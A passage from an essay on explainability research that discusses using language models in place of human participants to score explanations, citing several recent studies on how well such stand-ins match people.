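Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use another model in place of the human reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains this substitute to predict a model's outputs, once with explanations and once without. The explanations' score is the difference in accuracy. If the substitute is right 80% of the time without explanations and 88% with them, the score is 8 percentage points.

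The subtraction is necessary because a capable stand-in can often predict the answer from the input alone. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass explanations in this way. Subtracting the baseline stops this from inflating the score, but if the stand-in doesn't use the explanations, they all appear useless, including ones that would help a person.

The evidence that language models can stand in for people in these studies is mixed. *ConSim* (2025), which uses language models to test concept-based explanations, cites earlier work in which conclusions from such stand-ins tended to agree with those from human studies, but it presents them as an approximation, not a replacement. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found signs of bias and a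 lack of depth that prevented the model from simulating people accurately. They present this as a case study, not a general finding about stand-ins. Their task was also to judge how well a system learned someone's writing preferences, not to follow an explanation, and GPT-4o is an old model by now.

Small groups of people are also an imperfect standard. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) recruited 28 student volunteers, 18 of whom gave themselves the highest rating for familiarity with language models. The results might not apply to patients or loan applicants.

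Stand-ins are especially doubtful as a way to measure how much harder longer explanations are to use. In the alien experiments, longer rule sets made people slower but not significantly less accurate. A stand-in scored only on accuracy could therefore match people's answers perfectly without reflecting their extra effort. *ConSim* also removes concepts of low importance before giving explanations to the stand-in, because some would otherwise contain up to 500 concepts. This is a sensible way to keep prompts short, but it means the stand-in is never tested on the longest explanations.

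A more relevant check would be to repeat the human experiments with language models. Researchers could give a language model the alien rules and test whether new concepts cause it more difficulty than extra rules do. They would measure its errors under a tight limit on computation, rather than its response time. They could also show it the apartment with three bathrooms, with and without the formula, and test whether the formula makes it less likely to correct the price.
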